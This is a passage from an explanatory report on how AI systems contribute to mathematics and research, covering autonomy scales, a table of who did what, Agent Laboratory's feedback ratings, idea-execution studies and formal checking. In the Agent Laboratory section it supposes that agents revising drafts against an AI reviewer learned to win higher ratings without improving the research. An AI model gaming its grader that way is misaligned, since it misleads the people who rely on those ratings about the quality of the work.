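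*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) offers some evidence that AI and human accounts of mathematical results differ in emphasis. In its sample of public accounts, the AI texts gave more weight to claims that a question was closed and to links between fields, while the human texts gave more to methods, the conditions under which a result holds and the questions that follow. The AI texts came from a few institutions, so the difference may partly reflect how companies announce results.

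### When the model has the idea and people check it

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The best earlier method that made no random choices took time proportional to n × α(n), where n is the size of the network and α(n) grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network a computer could store. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) gives a method without the factor α(n). The practical gain may be small, but theorists had wanted such a method for decades.

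Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers, who credit the main ideas in their argument entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify the argument, then simplify and clarify it. Aaronson's wife Dana had spent roughly two years on the same problem.

Here the experts did most of their work once they had a result, which is a good time to intervene if mistakes are easy to discard. A false proof, for example, does no harm while it stays on a researcher's computer. The arrangement still requires people who can recognise a false proof, much as Claude Code worked better for users who knew their subject.

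A model may also succeed without following the route that experts would have planned. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the conjecture VP≠VNP. The conjecture implies that no reasonably small sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of a matrix. Researchers had developed a programme, geometric complexity theory, to answer a closely related question. The new proofs answer that question too, but Aaronson explains that they take a more direct route and don't use the programme. Telling the models to follow the programme might have made the task harder.

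### How autonomous were these projects?

Google DeepMind (2026) has proposed a scale for such cases that rates a result's significance separately from the AI's contribution. The contribution is graded as primarily human, human–AI collaboration or essentially autonomous. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), researchers asked DeepMind's agent Aletheia to calculate quantities called eigenweights, and it produced all the mathematical content of a paper without further help, which counts as essentially autonomous. Aletheia also solved one of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and people then worked with AI to generalise the solution, which counts as collaboration.

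On this scale, the November proof for Navier–Stokes is a collaboration. OpenAI's September proof is essentially autonomous if only mathematical ideas count, but a collaboration if steering the search counts too. The classification of the spanning-tree result also depends on which contributions count, because the model produced the ideas and people made the paper readable.

*The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes five levels of AI involvement in research. Even at the highest level, a person provides the question and outlines a plan, including the goals, the limits and the approaches that have already failed. The agent then writes a detailed plan and runs the experiments alone. If the outline is vague, the agent is more likely to spend too long on an unproductive direction.

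Since a single grade can hide who did what, the table separates the four jobs.

| Project | Source of the problem | Source of the approach | Who did the work | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force, September | OpenAI's staff, from a list of famous problems | Agents, with people steering; origin in dispute | Agents | GPT-6 Astra and Lean |
| Navier–Stokes without a force, November | A famous open problem | A strategy the field expected | Two mathematicians and AI | Lean |
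| Minimum spanning trees | A question open for decades | GPT-6.2 Astra | The model, then three researchers | The researchers |
| Aletheia's work on Erdős's problems | A public list of open problems | Aletheia | Aletheia | AI first, then human experts |

The column for the problem varies least. In every row, people had decided that the question was worth answering long before a model tried it. These cases are therefore strong evidence that models can plan a proof, but they tell us very little about whether models can choose a research programme.

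Views of what models can do alone also become outdated quickly. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* reported no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, outside narrow domains where a computer searches predefined possibilities. The entry in the first row of the table dates from five months later.

### What did feedback add to automated research?

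None of these mathematical projects tried the same problem under two arrangements, but *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison for machine learning research. In both modes, a person supplied the research idea, and agents then reviewed the literature, wrote a plan, prepared the data, ran experiments, interpreted the results and wrote a report. In the autonomous mode, each stage began as soon as the previous one ended. In the "co-pilot" mode, a researcher examined the output of each stage and either let the agents continue or made them repeat the stage with notes, for example to include a missing paper.

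Ten doctoral students rated the autonomous papers, which addressed five set questions. Each researcher in the co-pilot test produced one paper on a set question and one on their own topic, and outside researchers rated both. The raters used criteria from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The table covers papers that the agents wrote with o1-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Rating | Autonomous, rated by AI | Autonomous, rated by people | Co-pilot, rated by people |
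|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (out of 10) | 6.0 | 3.8 | 4.38 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.75 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.63 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| Contribution (out of 4) | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.13 |

Feedback raised the overall score by 0.58 points, but the score was still well below 5.85, the average for papers accepted by NeurIPS. Quality and clarity improved, but significance and contribution hardly changed. This makes sense if a paper's importance depends mostly on its idea, which came from a person in both modes.

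The difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers' average ratings on each type of topic are all multiples of a quarter, which is what a group of four would produce. The two sets of papers also had different raters and partly different topics.

Researchers who had guided the agents gave the experiments in their own papers 2.38 out of 5, while the students gave 3.2 to the experiments in the autonomous papers. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of getting agents to carry out a researcher's exact vision. Unlike an outside reader, someone with a particular experiment in mind can see where the agents fell short of it.

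The gap between the AI and human ratings is much larger than the gain from feedback. An institute that relied on the automated reviewers would have thought its average paper good enough for NeurIPS. The agents had also used a similar reviewer to revise their drafts, so they may have learned to get higher ratings from it without improving the research.

Later systems have developed both arrangements. *AgentRxiv* (2025) ran Agent Laboratory in its autonomous mode, although it acknowledges that the co-pilot mode can improve quality. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a workbench in which mathematicians direct Gemini agents on open-ended projects. It argues that research is rarely a series of isolated questions, because mathematicians must manage drafts, uncertain results and competing hypotheses over days or weeks. In October 2026, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still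 called human oversight of automated research essential, but it drew on Agent Laboratory's results, which came from models that are now about two years old.

### Who should propose the research idea?

In 2024, Si and colleagues found that experts judging research ideas on paper rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts, but less feasible. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested what happened when people carried the ideas out. They recruited 43 researchers in language technology and randomly gave each an idea from either an expert or a model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

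Ratings of the model's ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on all four measures: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas ended up with higher ratings on many of the measures.

In this experiment the model planned and people executed, the reverse of the human-directed arrangement. Because assignment was random, it is good evidence that a plan's attractiveness can be a poor predictor of its result, as it was for the currency plan in the editing experiments. It is weaker evidence about current models, because the ideas came from a 2024 system that never tested them, whereas an agent can now run a small experiment and drop an idea that fails. GPT-6 Astra's plans for the machine-data tasks were much better when it had worked with the data first.

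Models can also mislead people about which problems to work on. *All Quiet on the AI Front* (2026) describes undergraduates at a mathematics research programme in Duluth, Minnesota. Some worked hard on unpromising conjectures that an AI had suggested, and others gave up too early because an AI had called their problem difficult. Still others succeeded where AI systems had predicted little chance of progress. These are anecdotes from one summer, and human advisers make such mistakes too. The students found AI more reliable for smaller jobs, such as streamlining an argument or finding an example to show that an inequality can't be improved.

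### Is the difference a matter of checking?

*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) suggests that progress has been fast in some parts of mathematics because the results are easy to check. A program can check a formal proof, but an expert has to judge whether a result is new, whether it explains anything and where an approximation stops being valid.

A calculation shows why this matters so much for autonomous work. Suppose that agents make N attempts, that a share s of them are right, and that a checker accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

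s / (s + (1 − s) × f)

With 10,000 attempts and s = 0.001, about 10 answers are right. A reviewer who wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the others lets through about 500 errors, so only 2 per cent of the accepted answers are right. With a formal checker, f is practically zero, so only the 10 right answers are accepted. More attempts therefore produce more usable results with a formal checker, but with the fallible reviewer they mostly add errors that someone has to sort out. OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked together instead of making separate attempts, so these numbers don't describe that search.

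Lean verifies that an argument proves a formal statement, but someone must still check that the statement matches the original question. Lean also cannot assess whether the theorem is interesting.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The results in this section broadly fit that view. Models have solved famous problems with formal proofs, while automated reviewers badly overrated Agent Laboratory's papers. But the mathematics results are from late 2026 and Agent Laboratory is from early 2025, so better models may explain much of the contrast.

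There are two better arguments against a sharp divide between mathematics and open-ended research. First, planning a proof is also open-ended. OpenAI's agents had their proof before GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours formalizing it in Lean, so for most of the search they had no formal check of the whole proof and had to judge which partial ideas deserved more work. Second, models have improved at tasks no program can check. METR, for example, rated newer models higher at designing AI tests than models from a year earlier.

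Both arguments weaken the idea that a model can plan well only when a machine checks each step. Easy checking explains why people can trust a result they had little part in, but it explains less well how the model found it. Neither argument shows that the gap between models' performance on open-ended and verifiable work is closing. Models can get better at open-ended work while improving faster at verifiable work, and nobody has a common scale for comparing theorems with test designs.

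### The attempts that nobody hears about

All these cases come from a record in which successes are overrepresented. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI reports the solutions to Navier–Stokes and Euler but not how the work on the other problems ended. If the agents failed on all the others, autonomous work on famous problems is much less reliable than the announcement alone suggests.

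Google DeepMind reported how many of Erdős's problems its agent Aletheia attempted, and such totals are rare. Aletheia tried 700 problems listed as open and autonomously solved four that were still open, about 0.6 per cent. For another nine, the researchers found with its help that someone had already published a solution, often in an obscure paper. Someone who read only about the four successes would get a very different impression of the agent. The figures are from early 2026, so a current model would probably solve more.

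Another way to count failures is to fix the questions in advance. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a challenge from February 2026 that gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions. Mathematicians had picked questions that were unlikely to appear in the models' training data. A second round tested four systems on ten new problems. Entrants in the first round gave their models different amounts of help, so that round measured what people and models could achieve but did not separate the arrangements. To compare them, the organisers would have to randomly assign each model some problems to tackle alone and others to tackle with a mathematician.
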